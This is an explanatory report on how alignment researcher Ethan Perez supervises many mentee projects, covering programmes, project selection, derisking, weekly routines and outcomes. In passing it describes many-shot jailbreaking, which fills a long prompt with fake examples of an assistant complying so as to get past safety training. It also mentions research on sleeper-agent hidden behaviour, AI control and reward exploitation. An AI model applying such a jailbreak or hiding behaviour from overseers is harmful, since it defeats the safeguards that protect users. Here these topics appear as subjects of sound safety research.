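# How Ethan Perez supervises many alignment research projects at once

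## Who Ethan Perez is and how he came to supervise so many projects

Ethan Perez is an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. He leads a team that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He also supervises junior researchers from outside the company through three training programmes: MATS, the Astra Fellowship and the Anthropic Fellows Program. The programmes call them "scholars" or "fellows", but this report calls them all "mentees". A mentee spends several months on one project, usually with a few others, and aims to publish a paper at the end. Perez oversees several of these projects at once, in addition to his team's work.

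### Career and kind of research

Perez became interested in AI safety as a computer science undergraduate. According to *Ethan Perez*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he was particularly inspired by debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human decides which one has won. During an internship at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, he thought about putting off a PhD to start a robotics company with a friend, but he chose the PhD after a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser.

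Perez did his PhD at New York University, with a thesis on fixing undesirable behaviour in language models. Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela advised him, and the US National Science Foundation and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded him, according to *Ethan Perez*, a short biography from the research organisation FAR.AI. He also spent time at DeepMind, Facebook AI Research, Uber and Google. On the funding site Manifund, Perez says he helped develop retrieval-augmented generation, a now common technique in which a language model draws on outside documents when it answers.

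He joined Anthropic in 2022. MATS's *Aligning Language Models*, the page for his early group of mentees, describes him as leading a team on "model organisms of misalignment", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a hidden goal, so that they can study it. Later he led the adversarial robustness team, which tries to make models resist inputs meant to provoke harmful behaviour. An Anthropic recruitment notice from autumn 2026 lists him as leader of the Alignment Science team.

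Through all of this his method has stayed much the same, which is to run many quick experiments on language models. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), a guide for people who work with him, he calls it "highly experimental LLM alignment research, excluding interpretability". An LLM is a large language model, and interpretability is the study of what goes on inside one. His examples are model organisms, adversarial robustness, scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their overseers), chain-of-thought faithfulness (whether the reasoning a model writes out is what led to its answer) and process-based oversight (judging a model's steps and not just its final result).

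Questions of this sort often take little work to investigate, and sometimes a single message to a chatbot gives a useful hint. Perez describes an excellent collaborator as someone who discusses an idea with him one day and tells him the next whether it worked. In judging collaborators, he gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly and 20% to steering the project. For beginners he gives execution even more weight, because he has often chosen the direction himself.

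That division of labour partly explains how one person can supervise many projects. Perez provides the question, and the mentees put in nearly all the hours. Results also come fast enough that there is usually something to decide at a weekly meeting. If each experiment took three months, a supervisor would have far less to work with.

### What the three programmes provide

MATS, earlier called SERI MATS, is a research nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London that pairs new AI safety researchers with established ones. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads it, says it has supported 446 researchers. The main programme is full time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Mentees can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and more frequent contact on Slack. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most mentees weekly and help with planning, obstacles and deadlines. Mentees traditionally submit a research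 plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end.

Perez's projects generally take longer than that. Mentees who show promise can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts MATS accepted roughly 80% of those who applied.

Constellation, a Berkeley organisation with a shared workspace for AI safety researchers, runs the Astra Fellowship. According to Isaac O (2026), in *Astra Fellowship 2027*, the fellowship is now five months long, in person and fully funded. Perez had Astra mentees by early 2024. One of them, Henry Sleight, was then looking for a good way to fine-tune models (train them further) to resist attacks.

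Anthropic runs its own program, the Anthropic Fellows Program, which it announced in late 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Fellows would work full time for six months with Anthropic researchers as mentors, and each was to produce a paper as first or joint first author. Anthropic argued that safety research needed a broader pool of people and that its earlier work with outside collaborators had gone well, with about a dozen projects completed in the previous year. That count covers the whole company, and how many of the projects involved Perez is not public. They did include one of his best-known papers, on debate between language models, which won a best paper award at ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

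The terms have changed since the pilot. For the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered each mentee a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, both for four months. If a mentee uses the whole computing budget, the total is roughly $125,000, about half of it for computing. The goal is now a "public output", such as a paper submission.

Mentees in this scheme are not Anthropic employees. They work mainly with openly available models and interfaces that any paying customer can use. This lets Perez give projects to people who have no access to the company's internal systems.

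### From his own stream to a shared pool

MATS groups its mentors into "streams", each with its own research agenda. Perez had mentees there by the summer of 2023, among them John Hughes, who later worked with him as an independent researcher. Perez was then the only mentor in his stream. He proposed several projects, asked applicants to score how well each suited them, and used the scores to match people to projects. Every project had two to four people working full time, so he could have eight mentees across two projects. Each project generally also had a more experienced co-adviser who was closer to the daily work.

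He also took applications only from people who thought there was at least a 25% chance they would stay on after the programme. At the time, MATS lasted two months, and he expected a project to need another four to six months to finish. A supervisor who works this way accumulates projects because the old ones are still running when new people arrive.

More routes to supervising projects opened over the next two years. In *How I select alignment research projects*, an interview from April 2024, Perez mentioned "a lot of external collaborations" through Astra and MATS. The first cohort of the Anthropic Fellows Program began in March 2025. In the summer of 2026 the programmes overlapped, with MATS running from June to August and Anthropic's four-month cohorts starting in May and July. Perez was listed as a possible mentor for both.

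By then, a much larger stream, MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, had replaced his. It lists thirteen mentors including Perez, all now at Anthropic, who share one application, often supervise projects together and use common tools. It looks very much like an enlarged version of the stream he ran alone. Four of the six research areas on his old page reappear on the megastream's page, some nearly word for word. The new page also adds security and AI control, which means techniques for preventing disaster even if a model is actively working against its overseers.

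The larger change for Perez was that he no longer has to think of every project himself, because dozens of researchers from several organisations pitch ideas at the start of the programme. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions at its milestones. Others can join as co-mentors; some are as involved as the primary mentor, while others attend meetings only as needed.

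This makes it hard to say how many projects he supervises, because it depends on how much involvement counts as supervision. Neither his posts nor the programmes' pages say how many mentees or projects he has at any one time. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* he says only that he is "involved in a lot of projects", which he gives as a reason he forgets the details of an experiment between meetings. MATS does give a total for Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has worked with about 60 of its mentees over the years. Its summer 2026 round, the largest so far, had 120 mentees and 100 mentors, but neither this nor Nanda's total shows how many Perez supervises.

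Anthropic has since begun to adapt the model for senior people. The autumn 2026 notice that lists Perez as a team leader is for the Anthropic Residency, a paid placement of six weeks to six months for professors, company founders and experienced engineers who want to move into AI safety. He is again a potential mentor.

### What he and his mentees have written about it

Most of what outsiders know about how Perez works comes from four posts on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. He wrote one of them, *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (dated 29 February 2024 on his profile there), to speed up new collaborators. It ends with the default rules for projects he supervises outside Anthropic. He has edited it since, for instance to add a lesson from a paper published in December 2024.

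The interview followed on 10 April 2024. Sleight and Mikita Balesni, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, asked Perez how he picks projects. The post is a lightly edited transcript in which Perez mainly discusses his own choices and gives some separate advice for junior researchers.

The other two posts date from January 2025, and former MATS mentees did most of the writing. *Tips On Empirical Research Slides*, by James Chua and Hughes, explains how to present a week's results to a busy supervisor. Chua worked under a different mentor, Owain Evans, so the advice doesn't describe Perez alone. It starts from the premise that "Your mentor manages multiple projects and people" and needs reminding what each mentee is doing. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, by Hughes and Perez, followed twelve days later and covers software and working habits. They released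 it with two collections of code that Perez's MATS mentees already shared, so that new projects wouldn't have to start from nothing.

People who are part of this arrangement wrote all four posts as advice, so the posts are better evidence of how Perez intends his projects to run than of how any particular project went. A reader commenting on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* asked whether its emphasis on fast implementation still holds, now that anyone with an AI agent can run a batch of experiments from a single conversation. The reader thought the hard part had become keeping direction and understanding the results. Anthropic similarly argues in its Residency notice that framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing matter more and more as models improve. If that is right, the advice on coding speed and tools is now much more dated than the advice on choosing and supervising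 projects.

### Experiments, ideas and projects

Perez's advice covers work on three very different scales, and it is easy to read a remark about one as a remark about another.

An experiment is a single test, such as a few messages to a model or an overnight training run. Perez wants any experiment that people repeat often to finish within about 16 hours.

An idea is a guess that some method or question deserves more work. Testing one takes several experiments and typically a day to a week. Perez and his mentees call this "derisking", which means running the smallest test that could show whether the idea is worth a full project. One example is many-shot jailbreaking, which gets around a model's safety training by filling a long prompt with made-up examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. According to Hughes and Perez, a notebook with about 50 lines of code was enough to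 derisk it.

A mentee's project is much bigger than either. Two to four people work on it for half a year or more, and it has a supervisor and a budget and is meant to produce a paper.

Perez tells researchers to expect many of their experiments and ideas to fail. He doesn't say how often his mentees' projects fail, and the rate can't be inferred from the rest of his advice, because a project can have dozens of failed experiments and a few abandoned ideas and still produce a paper.

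## Choosing, testing and dropping projects

### The trial week

Mentees in the megastream choose a project at the start of the programme. Researchers open with pitches, and mentees can add their own ideas. According to MATS, mentees then have about a week to derisk and try out the projects that interest them before they submit their preferences. MATS assigns projects from the second week, and the person who pitched each project becomes its primary mentor. A newer MATS page for the stream, *Anthropic*, gives the same timetable. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, mentors also pitch projects, and mentees choose one and, according to Anthropic, shape it with their mentor.

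In Perez's old stream, applicants scored his projects before working on any of them. Now they can try some of the work first. This probably prevents some bad matches, but it also favours projects that show a result within days. A project that needs a month of preparation would have little to show after a trial week, though Perez would count the long preparation against it anyway.

### The cheapest test first

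A week is long enough because most first tests involve no training and hardly any code. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* sets out an order for trying an idea, and Perez wants a very strong reason before anyone skips a step:

1. The researcher sends 10 to 100 messages to several models in an ordinary chat window and rewrites the prompt to deal with the mistakes that turn up.
2. They add between one and ten ideal answers to the prompt as examples.
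3. They find a source of labelled data and put in many more examples, perhaps as many as the prompt can hold.
4. They try best-of-N sampling, in which the model answers the same prompt N times and a second model picks the best answer. Perez thinks 8 answers are all right and 100 are great.
5. They fine-tune the model on examples, which usually means experimenting with settings such as the learning rate.
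6. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, gets a score for each and learns to produce answers that score higher.

Later steps take more resources. Reinforcement learning is "generally a last resort" because it takes more time, more computing and more complicated code. Earlier steps can also expose problems with later ones. Best-of-N sampling often scores about as well as reinforcement learning, and the researcher can read the answers that scored highest. If those answers are bad, the scoring is faulty, and reinforcement learning would have taught the model to exploit the faulty scoring.

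Running the quicker test first can save a lot of time. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a chat test takes one hour, a training experiment takes 40, and each has a 30% chance of showing that the idea is hopeless. A researcher who starts with the chat test spends 29 hours on average, because 30% of the time the training never happens, compared with nearly 41 hours for one who starts with the training.

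Miranda (2026), who teaches a research course at Stanford, gives students a slightly different rule. They should reduce a project's biggest uncertainty first, and working fast won't help if they pick the wrong one. This usually agrees with Perez's rule, but the two can conflict. If the main doubt about an idea is whether some behaviour survives reinforcement learning, a hundred chat messages will resolve very little of it. A failed prompt also doesn't prove that fine-tuning would fail, so Perez's order is better for finding quick successes than for ruling ideas out.

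Coding agents have since made first tests even easier. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a researcher who used to ask a student to run a short test to see whether a question was worth pursuing. The researcher can now do this alone with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a few days of computing. A supervisor could test ideas in the same way before pitching them and give mentees only the ones that look promising.

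### Starting from a result or from a problem

Perez finds projects in two ways. In top-down selection, he starts with a problem he wants to solve and looks for an approach. In bottom-up selection, he starts with a technique or result that looks promising and works out during or after the project which problem it serves.

Perez's small project on situational awareness (a model's ability to tell a test from real use) was bottom-up. He says in the interview that he woke up with an idea for a question, tried it on some models and got interesting answers. He knew other researchers cared about the subject but hadn't ranked it against other problems. If an idea like this turns out to be unimportant, he may have lost only a couple of hours.

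With adversarial robustness, he started from the problem instead. He expected that people would soon be able to do serious harm by jailbreaking models, so someone had to solve the problem before models became much more capable. But he had no argument from first principles for a particular method. His team could train the model to resist attacks, monitor it while people used it, or examine its internals, and they decided partly by seeing what worked. Balesni suggested that Perez generally chooses the topic top-down and the method bottom-up. Perez gave situational awareness as a counterexample and said he wasn't sure which approach he used more.

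Whether to start by experimenting or reading depends partly on how much other people have already done. When a new generation of models comes out, Perez encourages all his collaborators to play with it and see what they find, because nobody has explored it yet. In a crowded field like attacks on image models, he would have them read more first. Experiments also can't answer every question. Before the "sleeper agents" paper, which found that safety training can fail to remove hidden behaviour, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about what kind of faulty model was worth building.

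Perez thinks alignment researchers underrate the bottom-up approach. He has seen many junior researchers read for a month, find a good criticism of every idea and get discouraged, when they could have run a fine-tuning experiment in an hour. But he says a purely bottom-up approach will probably work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor gives them a good direction. The pitch session fits this advice because the mentor provides a direction and the mentee then finds out what works.

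In a comment under the interview, he explains that he has this preference because he believes some existing research agendas are promising but short of people to carry them out, so a fast team could double the amount of good work on one of them. He says that anyone who doesn't find the existing agendas promising, as some of his critics don't, shouldn't select projects this way.

### Before committing to a project

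Before he commits to a project, Perez often writes a two-page proposal describing the problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run. For a bottom-up idea, he writes up about a day's worth of experiments and why they might matter. He sends the document to people whose judgement on AI safety he respects and to people who know how hard the experiments would be.

The most useful comment at this stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded completely. Perez says people at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, are particularly good at spotting this. He couldn't learn this from a quick experiment, so he needs the proposal as well as the derisking.

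He also checks what others are doing. A day of reading is enough to find out whether earlier work is relevant, and a 30-minute call to compare plans with another group. The other group is almost always working on a somewhat different problem. If they are working on the same problem and have already made progress, he would join them or do something else.

Perez sees it as a red flag if each round of testing takes more than a day, or if the first result takes a month of work. Either delay makes it hard to learn from one experiment and quickly try another. He makes exceptions for very good ideas. He thinks, for example, that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, may have taken OpenAI many months of staff time to get going. But he would normally look for a simpler experiment that gives similar information. His guide suggests using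 a smaller model or cutting the test set to between 300 and 1,000 examples.

Hughes and Perez distinguish "de-risk mode", in which researchers run quick tests to see whether an idea is feasible, from "extended project mode", which can begin once those tests succeed. In de-risk mode, researchers write rough code in notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results, and spend little time documenting code or reviewing each other's. When the project starts to need a lot of computing or more collaborators, they turn the notebooks into a maintainable codebase with tests and reviews, because a single bug could force them to repeat weeks of experiments. The rewrite often uncovers bugs, since it's easy to run the pieces of a notebook in the wrong order.

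A few projects start in the extended mode because they need complicated infrastructure or someone has already de-risked them. Perez is in de-risk mode for about 75% of his work. Mentees who see one project through to a paper probably spend more of their time on sustained engineering than he does, although Hughes and Perez say much of their research stays in de-risk mode for a long time.

### Switching to something better

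Projects that have clearly failed are easy to drop. Perez worries more about projects that keep making a little progress without ever producing a strong result, because they can take up a lot of time. In the middle of one, a researcher can always truthfully say that more work would be useful. Perez finds it more helpful to ask whether the best alternative would be more useful, so he keeps a clear idea of what else he could be doing. Having an alternative in mind also makes it emotionally easier to stop, because he is leaving for something he is more excited about.

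Perez spent about 20% of his time, alongside his main project, on a project about evaluations, which are sets of test questions for models. He wanted to know whether models would say they were power-seeking or admit to other undesirable traits. He wrote some questions himself and sent them to the data company Surge, whose workers wrote many more. Each round took about a week, and he kept finding that the questions were harder to write than he had expected.

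One Friday, Perez told his collaborators that he would get language models to write the evaluations over the weekend. By the end of the weekend, he had hundreds that worked. His main project had produced some results, but the new results were so much more promising that continuing that project "wasn't even a question".

Perez is remembering one case that turned out well, and he doesn't describe the side projects that went nowhere. But the case does show that comparing two projects requires doing some work on both. He could see that the evaluations were the better project because he had kept them going in the background.

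An alternative approach can also come from a conversation. As an intern at DeepMind, Perez was searching through large collections of Google queries for questions that people couldn't answer. A colleague asked whether he had tried generating them with a language model, and sent him some generated questions right after the meeting. Perez changed the project's direction that week, and it eventually became a paper on using language models to find faults in other language models.

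### Failure and the number of attempts

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez writes that there are often many reasonable ideas and no way to know which will work, so researchers need to take "a lot of shots on goal". The first idea that works might be the fifth or the twentieth. He also tells them that "Every experiment is a win" if they learn from it. He considers this more accurate than hoping for every experiment to succeed, and easier to sustain, since many will fail. People who run more experiments also get better at choosing them, and stay motivated more easily because more things work.

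One reader of the guide doubted that failures teach much that applies elsewhere, and thought the reason to try many ideas is to find one that works. The reader borrowed the term "swamp" from Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, for the situation where a project depends on a technique and no version of it works. Perez agreed that speed helps people get out of a swamp, but added that language model researchers should rarely be in one, because there are usually easier problems to work on. The reader has a point about failures, because a failed prompt rules out only that prompt unless the researcher finds out why it failed.

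Trying more ideas raises the chance that at least one works. Suppose each idea has a 10% chance of working (an illustrative figure, not one from Perez), and one idea's failure doesn't change the chances of the others. The chance that *n* ideas all fail is then 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 65% with ten ideas and 88% with twenty.

But ideas for the same project are rarely independent, because they often rely on the same model, data or way of measuring success. Suppose they all depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. Each idea has a 20% chance of working if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false, so its overall chance is still 10%. But ten ideas now give only a 45% chance of at least one success, and twenty give 49%. No number of ideas can raise that chance above 50%, so it would be better to test the assumption or try something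 that doesn't depend on it.

Correlation between projects can greatly reduce the chance that several succeed. In *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?*, Lo (2021) imagines a fund that backs 150 cancer drugs, each with a 5% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least three successes is 98.2%. It falls to 89.3% if the outcomes have a correlation of 10%, to 56.1% at 40% and to 22.9% at 80%.

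The time and money each attempt takes matter just as much. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* estimates that about 2% of drug targets lead to a licensed drug. At that rate, a company would need 114 independent programmes for a 90% chance of one success, and Lo estimates that developing a single cancer drug costs $200 million. Perez can let most of his ideas fail because each takes so little time. Twenty ideas take about four weeks of work at a day each, but nearly five months at a week each. A mentee's project takes far longer, so the reasons for trying many ideas don't necessarily justify starting many projects.

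### One project per mentee

Although Perez follows many projects himself, he advises most junior researchers to work on only one. His reason is that each project requires time for meetings, reading papers and learning the code before someone can contribute. New researchers need more time for this because they know less about the field.

In the interview, Perez roughly estimates that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project produces almost nothing, and that one who spends 30 contributes about 10 useful hours. He says that at 60 or more, they know the whole codebase, have earlier experiments to build on and get more out of every hour.

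If each project takes 20 hours a week before it yields anything, someone who works 60 hours has 40 useful hours with one project, 20 with two and none with three. Perez made these numbers up in conversation, and they aren't a recommendation to work 60 hours. His guide warns about burnout and suggests increasing hours only when it feels comfortable, over months or years. But even if each project needed only half as much time before yielding anything, adding a second would still use up 10 useful hours a week.

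A supervisor can still run projects in parallel, because the mentees pay most of this cost.

Mentees still need alternatives to compare their project with. Perez suggests they talk to people about other directions and perhaps write a two-page proposal for one that seems interesting, which takes little extra time each week. If others like the idea, mentees can pause their current project, spend a week derisking the new one, and then decide which to continue.

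## Supervising many projects, and what mentees say about it

### The weekly routine

Most of the project rules in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* are about communication. Perez wrote them for junior researchers. Someone with two or more first-author machine learning papers can work more independently, and anyone on a project can suggest a different arrangement.

All messages about a project go in its own Slack channel, so collaborators can see what the others are doing without Perez passing it on. After every full day of work, each mentee posts a short update on what they did last, what they plan to do next, and anything that is blocking or worrying them. Perez skims these and doesn't always answer. Without them, the weekly meeting would be his main chance to notice that someone was spending days on something unnecessary. Hughes and Perez add that writing the updates helps mentees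 plan their next steps.

The team meets Perez once a week and normally presents its results as slides, which he finds easier to follow than a spoken account or a long document. The mentees decide what to discuss, and he usually comes without questions of his own. They bring plots or tables, a list of questions, a rough time for each item and a ranked list of next steps. He wants the ranked list even when they aren't sure what to do, because people who know less about a project find it easier to rank options than to think of them. The mentees do most of the planning and Perez corrects it, though he has almost nothing to correct with his best collaborators.

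Chua and Hughes recommend that the first slide recap the last meeting and show whether the week's experiments worked. If they did, the mentor will look for mistakes and missing controls, and if they didn't, for the cause. An agenda follows, with the number of slides and minutes for each topic. Charts come with the prompt and error bars so that people in the meeting can challenge the conclusion. For a success rate *p* measured on *N* samples, Chua and Hughes use a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) and multiply it by 1.96 to get a 95% confidence interval. If a model succeeds on half of its samples, the margin is about 31 percentage points either way with 10 samples and less than 6 with 300.

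Chua at first spent one to two days a week on slides, and later about half a day. Chua says that making the slides improved the experiments, because it exposed wide error bars and missing controls. A reader of the post objected that nobody should spend an hour of their own time to save their audience five minutes. The reader would be right if the slides only saved the supervisor's time, because ten teams that each spend half a day on slides use about 40 hours to improve ten one-hour meetings.

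Perez also asks each mentee to book a one-to-one meeting every four weeks, even if they have nothing to discuss, because some problems don't come up in front of a group. Mentees can book extra time in his calendar whenever they like. He says people have basically never booked too much, and the usual mistake is to book too little.

Full-time mentees should also meet their other collaborators at least once a week without Perez. In the megastream, some teams meet briefly every day without their mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* programme page. The Anthropic Fellows Program has a similar basic structure. Anthropic offered its first mentees weekly research meetings and discussions over Slack.

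### What he looks for in a collaborator

Perez gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly, with 45 points for implementation speed and 25 for getting things to work, which includes finding out why a method fails and fixing it. He gives 20% to direction, split equally between day-to-day choices and the larger choice of what to research. Clear communication gets 5%, and the last 5% is for everything else, such as helping teammates, taking feedback well and being open about problems.

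He describes this as a high bar. After five years of research, he had only recently started to meet some of the criteria himself, and he still didn't meet others. But he thinks most people can become good or great at them with 6 to 18 months of deliberate practice.

Communication gets surprisingly little weight, given how many of Perez's rules are about it, but updates and slides are only useful if there are results to put in them. He wants mentees to have so many results that an hour-long meeting feels too short and they have to pick the ones that affect a decision. He can then spend the meeting helping them choose what to do next. If a team has spent the week stuck on a bug, he may need to learn the team's code before he can help, and he can't do that for every project.

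Mentees also have to make most decisions without him. A team that tests an idea every working day gets through 60 ideas in a 12-week programme but has only 12 weekly meetings with him. If its members work fast but choose badly, they can waste most of a week before he notices. This is why the 70% also covers choosing good next steps between meetings.

Programmes can test for some of this before they accept anyone. At Perez's suggestion, MATS hired CodeSignal, a company that runs programming tests, to screen applicants for its winter 2023-24 programme. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 40% of the people MATS accepted had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. The test covered general programming, not machine learning, and MATS could afford it for only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants.

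### How many hours it takes

The table shows roughly how much time Perez would spend each week if he supervised ten projects under his own rules. The number of projects is made up, and so are the half hour for each one-to-one and the minute to read each update.

| Weekly task | Hours with one mentee per project | Hours with three mentees per project |
|---|---|---|
| Ten one-hour project meetings | 10 | 10 |
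| Half-hour one-to-ones every four weeks | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Reading daily updates | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Total | about 12 | about 16 |

The meetings alone take 11 to 14 hours. The table leaves out extra meetings, commenting on drafts and reading papers. Perez also leads a team at Anthropic.

Supervision would take Perez far longer if he met every mentee individually each week. In MATS's agent foundations stream, which studies the theory behind trustworthy AI, the mentor by default meets each mentee one-on-one for an hour every week and also holds a two-hour group meeting. With 30 mentees, that schedule would take 32 hours a week.

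Perez's mentees get less individual attention as a result. They each have one private meeting with him every four weeks, or about three in a 12-week programme. Apart from Slack and any extra meetings they book, they get just over an hour of his time a week, and they share most of it with their teammates. In MATS's winter 2023-24 cohort, the median mentee estimated that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them.

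*Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers. When Rocket and colleagues asked MATS mentors about taking on one more mentee, 95% said it would take time from their own projects, and 20% said it would take time from their other mentees. Perez can supervise more people than he would have time for alone because others do part of the work.

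### Who does the rest of the supervising

Co-mentors do some of the supervising. On a megastream project, mentees go to the primary mentor first for advice, so Perez could be closely involved in the projects he pitched and occasionally advise on several others as a co-mentor. That would take less time than the table suggests.

Shared code also saves him from solving the same technical problems on every project. Hughes and Perez released two code collections. One has tools for common jobs, such as sending many requests to a model at once, fine-tuning and managing prompts. The other is a template with worked examples, which many of Perez's mentees copy when they start a project. Hughes and Perez think that without a template, new researchers duplicate each other's work and unknowingly make choices that slow them down.

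MATS's research managers took on part of what Perez had been doing in his one-to-ones. Before autumn 2023, MATS offered mentees optional coaching on things like productivity and career plans, and the coaches didn't usually talk to mentors. MATS and Perez then tried having a staff member meet each of his mentees every week to ask how the project was going, what the main bottlenecks were, how much computing they needed and whether they had feedback for Perez. The staff member summarised the answers in a weekly report to him and, by speaking to all his mentees, could also notice when several of them had the same problem.

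Perez said the notes provided "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" and wished they had started sooner. MATS then made this its main form of support for the winter 2023-24 programme and surveyed the participants at the end. Perez isn't listed as a mentor for that winter, so the results are about other people's mentees.

Of the 56 mentees who completed the survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once. The median mentee thought this had helped them get 10% more done and gain 10 productive hours over the ten-week programme. On average, mentees rated their likelihood of recommending research management at 7.9 out of 10. Only 7% thought their mentor would have been both willing to provide the same support and better at it.

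The median mentor also reported getting 10% more done, but gaining only four productive hours, or 24 minutes a week. The median mentor said the research management was worth as much to them as a $3,000 grant, and the median mentee said $1,000. The mentors' answers total $88,000 and average $5,900, so only about 15 mentors replied. Among mentors who had a research manager, 40% thought the manager could use more research experience.

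MATS staff ran this survey about their own service, and people are bad at estimating how productive they would have been without something. Still, a mentor who values the service at thousands of dollars while gaining four hours must be getting something besides time, and the mentors' comments suggest that it is information. One said the research manager picked up small doubts and dissatisfactions that the mentor would otherwise have noticed much later or not at all. Another switched from group meetings to individual ones because mentees told the research manager they preferred them.

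### What mentees say

One of Perez's first MATS mentees had left a job as a machine learning engineer to work on alignment, and every organisation they had applied to had rejected them. They joined his stream in June 2023 to work on making models' written reasoning more transparent. They stayed until about March 2024, when they submitted a paper.

In an account of that time, the mentee says they mainly learned soft skills. Their slides for the weekly meetings with Perez were poor at first and improved after they started showing them to other mentees beforehand. Perez taught them to look for the smallest experiment that would change their mind, such as trying a prompt before fine-tuning. By the end, they could predict what he would say about a result and which experiments he would want next. Perez tells all mentees to aim for this. It also makes them much less work to supervise, since they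 don't have to wait for advice they can predict.

Much of the help the mentee describes came from people other than Perez. Miles Turpin, a researcher who co-mentored the project, helped with its direction. A teammate, Edward Rees, taught the mentee coding tricks while they programmed together. MATS's coaches helped with procrastination, disagreements and planning. For instance, the mentee learned to test a Friday deadline by asking whether they would be surprised if the work still wasn't finished on Saturday. The mentee was very happy with the programme.

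John Hughes, who joined in the same summer, later became one of those people. He had been a machine learning engineer at Speechmatics in Cambridge, according to MATS's *John Hughes*. He went on to work with Anthropic as a contractor and is now an AI control researcher there. He led a MATS workshop on research workflows in the winter of 2023-24 and wrote most of the workflow guide. He and Perez say that daily meetings with close collaborators are essential for agreeing on priorities and finishing on time. Hughes clearly thinks the system works, but he helped build it, so he is not an independent judge.

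An Astra mentee who had worked with Perez for several months commented under his guide that his collaborators underestimate how useful it is to overcommunicate with him and "routinely underbook meetings to ask for his support". This supports Perez's own complaint about booking. It also means that mentees can have open access to his calendar and still not ask for help, perhaps because they worry about bothering someone who is obviously busy.

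Perez mentions less successful cases only briefly. He says in the interview that people have worked with him, disagreed with his way of doing research and left to do something else. He jokes that this is tragic, but thinks the experience helped them form their own opinions. None of the three accounts above comes from someone who left for that reason. Two of the writers finished papers with him, and the third was still his mentee.

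The MATS survey includes more critical comments, although they are about other mentors. One mentee said their mentor knew the project only at a high level. This gave them freedom, but they would have liked more involvement, and they got much of their help from another mentee and their research manager. Another mentee worked remotely and, in the last two or three weeks, met their mentor only once a week for 20 to 30 minutes. They spent most of that time reporting on their work and got almost no help over Slack. Such complaints seem to have been unusual, as mentees rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average, but anyone who supervises many projects risks giving mentees too little help.

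Unhappy mentees who need a reference from their mentor are also unlikely to criticise that mentor in public. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, which doesn't name a mentor, is by someone who joined MATS with no PhD, formal research experience or first-author papers at highly rated conferences. It advises people in that position to put their time into the project and earn a good reference from their mentor before spending it on job applications.

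### When it goes wrong

Perez says he sometimes misses Slack messages or takes one to seven days to answer. MATS lists other streams with faster replies, including one whose mentors respond within a day and another whose mentor typically answers within two. A week is a long wait in a 12-week programme. Perez tells mentees to tag him in anything he might want to see, send a direct message if something is urgent or private, and book a call if he isn't responsive enough. They can also ask their co-mentor or teammates, who will often know more than he does about code questions.

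Perez forgets details between meetings, so he may be unable to interpret a result if the update leaves out one or two facts about how the mentee ran the experiment. He may then not see the clarification for another 12 hours or more. He therefore asks mentees to include all the relevant context in every update, as if the reader remembered nothing. The weekly slides start with a recap for the same reason, and keeping a single slide deck for the whole project lets everyone go back to earlier results.

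Perez says he is good at helping people once he knows what is wrong, but that he can spend a lot of effort trying to work out whether a mentee is happy or where they are stuck, often without success. He asks mentees to overcommunicate and to tell him immediately if they are struggling, have trouble with a collaborator or think he could support them better. They have a regular chance to do so in the one-to-ones.

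But a mentee who is afraid to admit a problem may not mention it in a one-to-one either. Rocket and colleagues point out that mentors help decide who can continue in the programme, which gives mentees a reason to hide their difficulties. The research manager's weekly check-in partly solves this, because it happens whether or not the mentee asks for help and isn't run by the mentor.

Having a research manager can't completely solve the problem of mentees keeping quiet, because the manager reports to the mentor. If the manager told Perez everything a mentee said, mentees would have the same reason to keep quiet with the manager. MATS planned to pass information on only with the mentee's consent, and the research manager who wrote the reports for Perez used to let his mentees edit the reports first.

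## What the projects produced, and the argument for deeper work

### Papers and job offers

The public figures on what mentees produce cover whole programmes, not Perez's own projects. Anthropic counted about a dozen outside collaborations finished in the year before it announced the Fellows Program, and says top venues published many of them. In a notice for the 2026 cohorts, it reports that over 80% of mentees in earlier cohorts produced papers and over 40% received a full-time offer, though some may have declined, so the share who joined could be lower.

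These are high rates, but the mentees were already strong when they arrived. Applicants go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion, and some of those who pass would have written a paper anyway. Nobody knows how much lower the rates would have been without the programme. Anthropic could estimate this roughly by comparing applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, though part of any difference might come from having Anthropic's name on a CV.

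The job offers are even harder to interpret, because Anthropic both trains the participants and hires them. After four months of working with someone, its staff know far more about them than they could learn from interviews. A high offer rate may mostly show that the programme is a good way to recruit.

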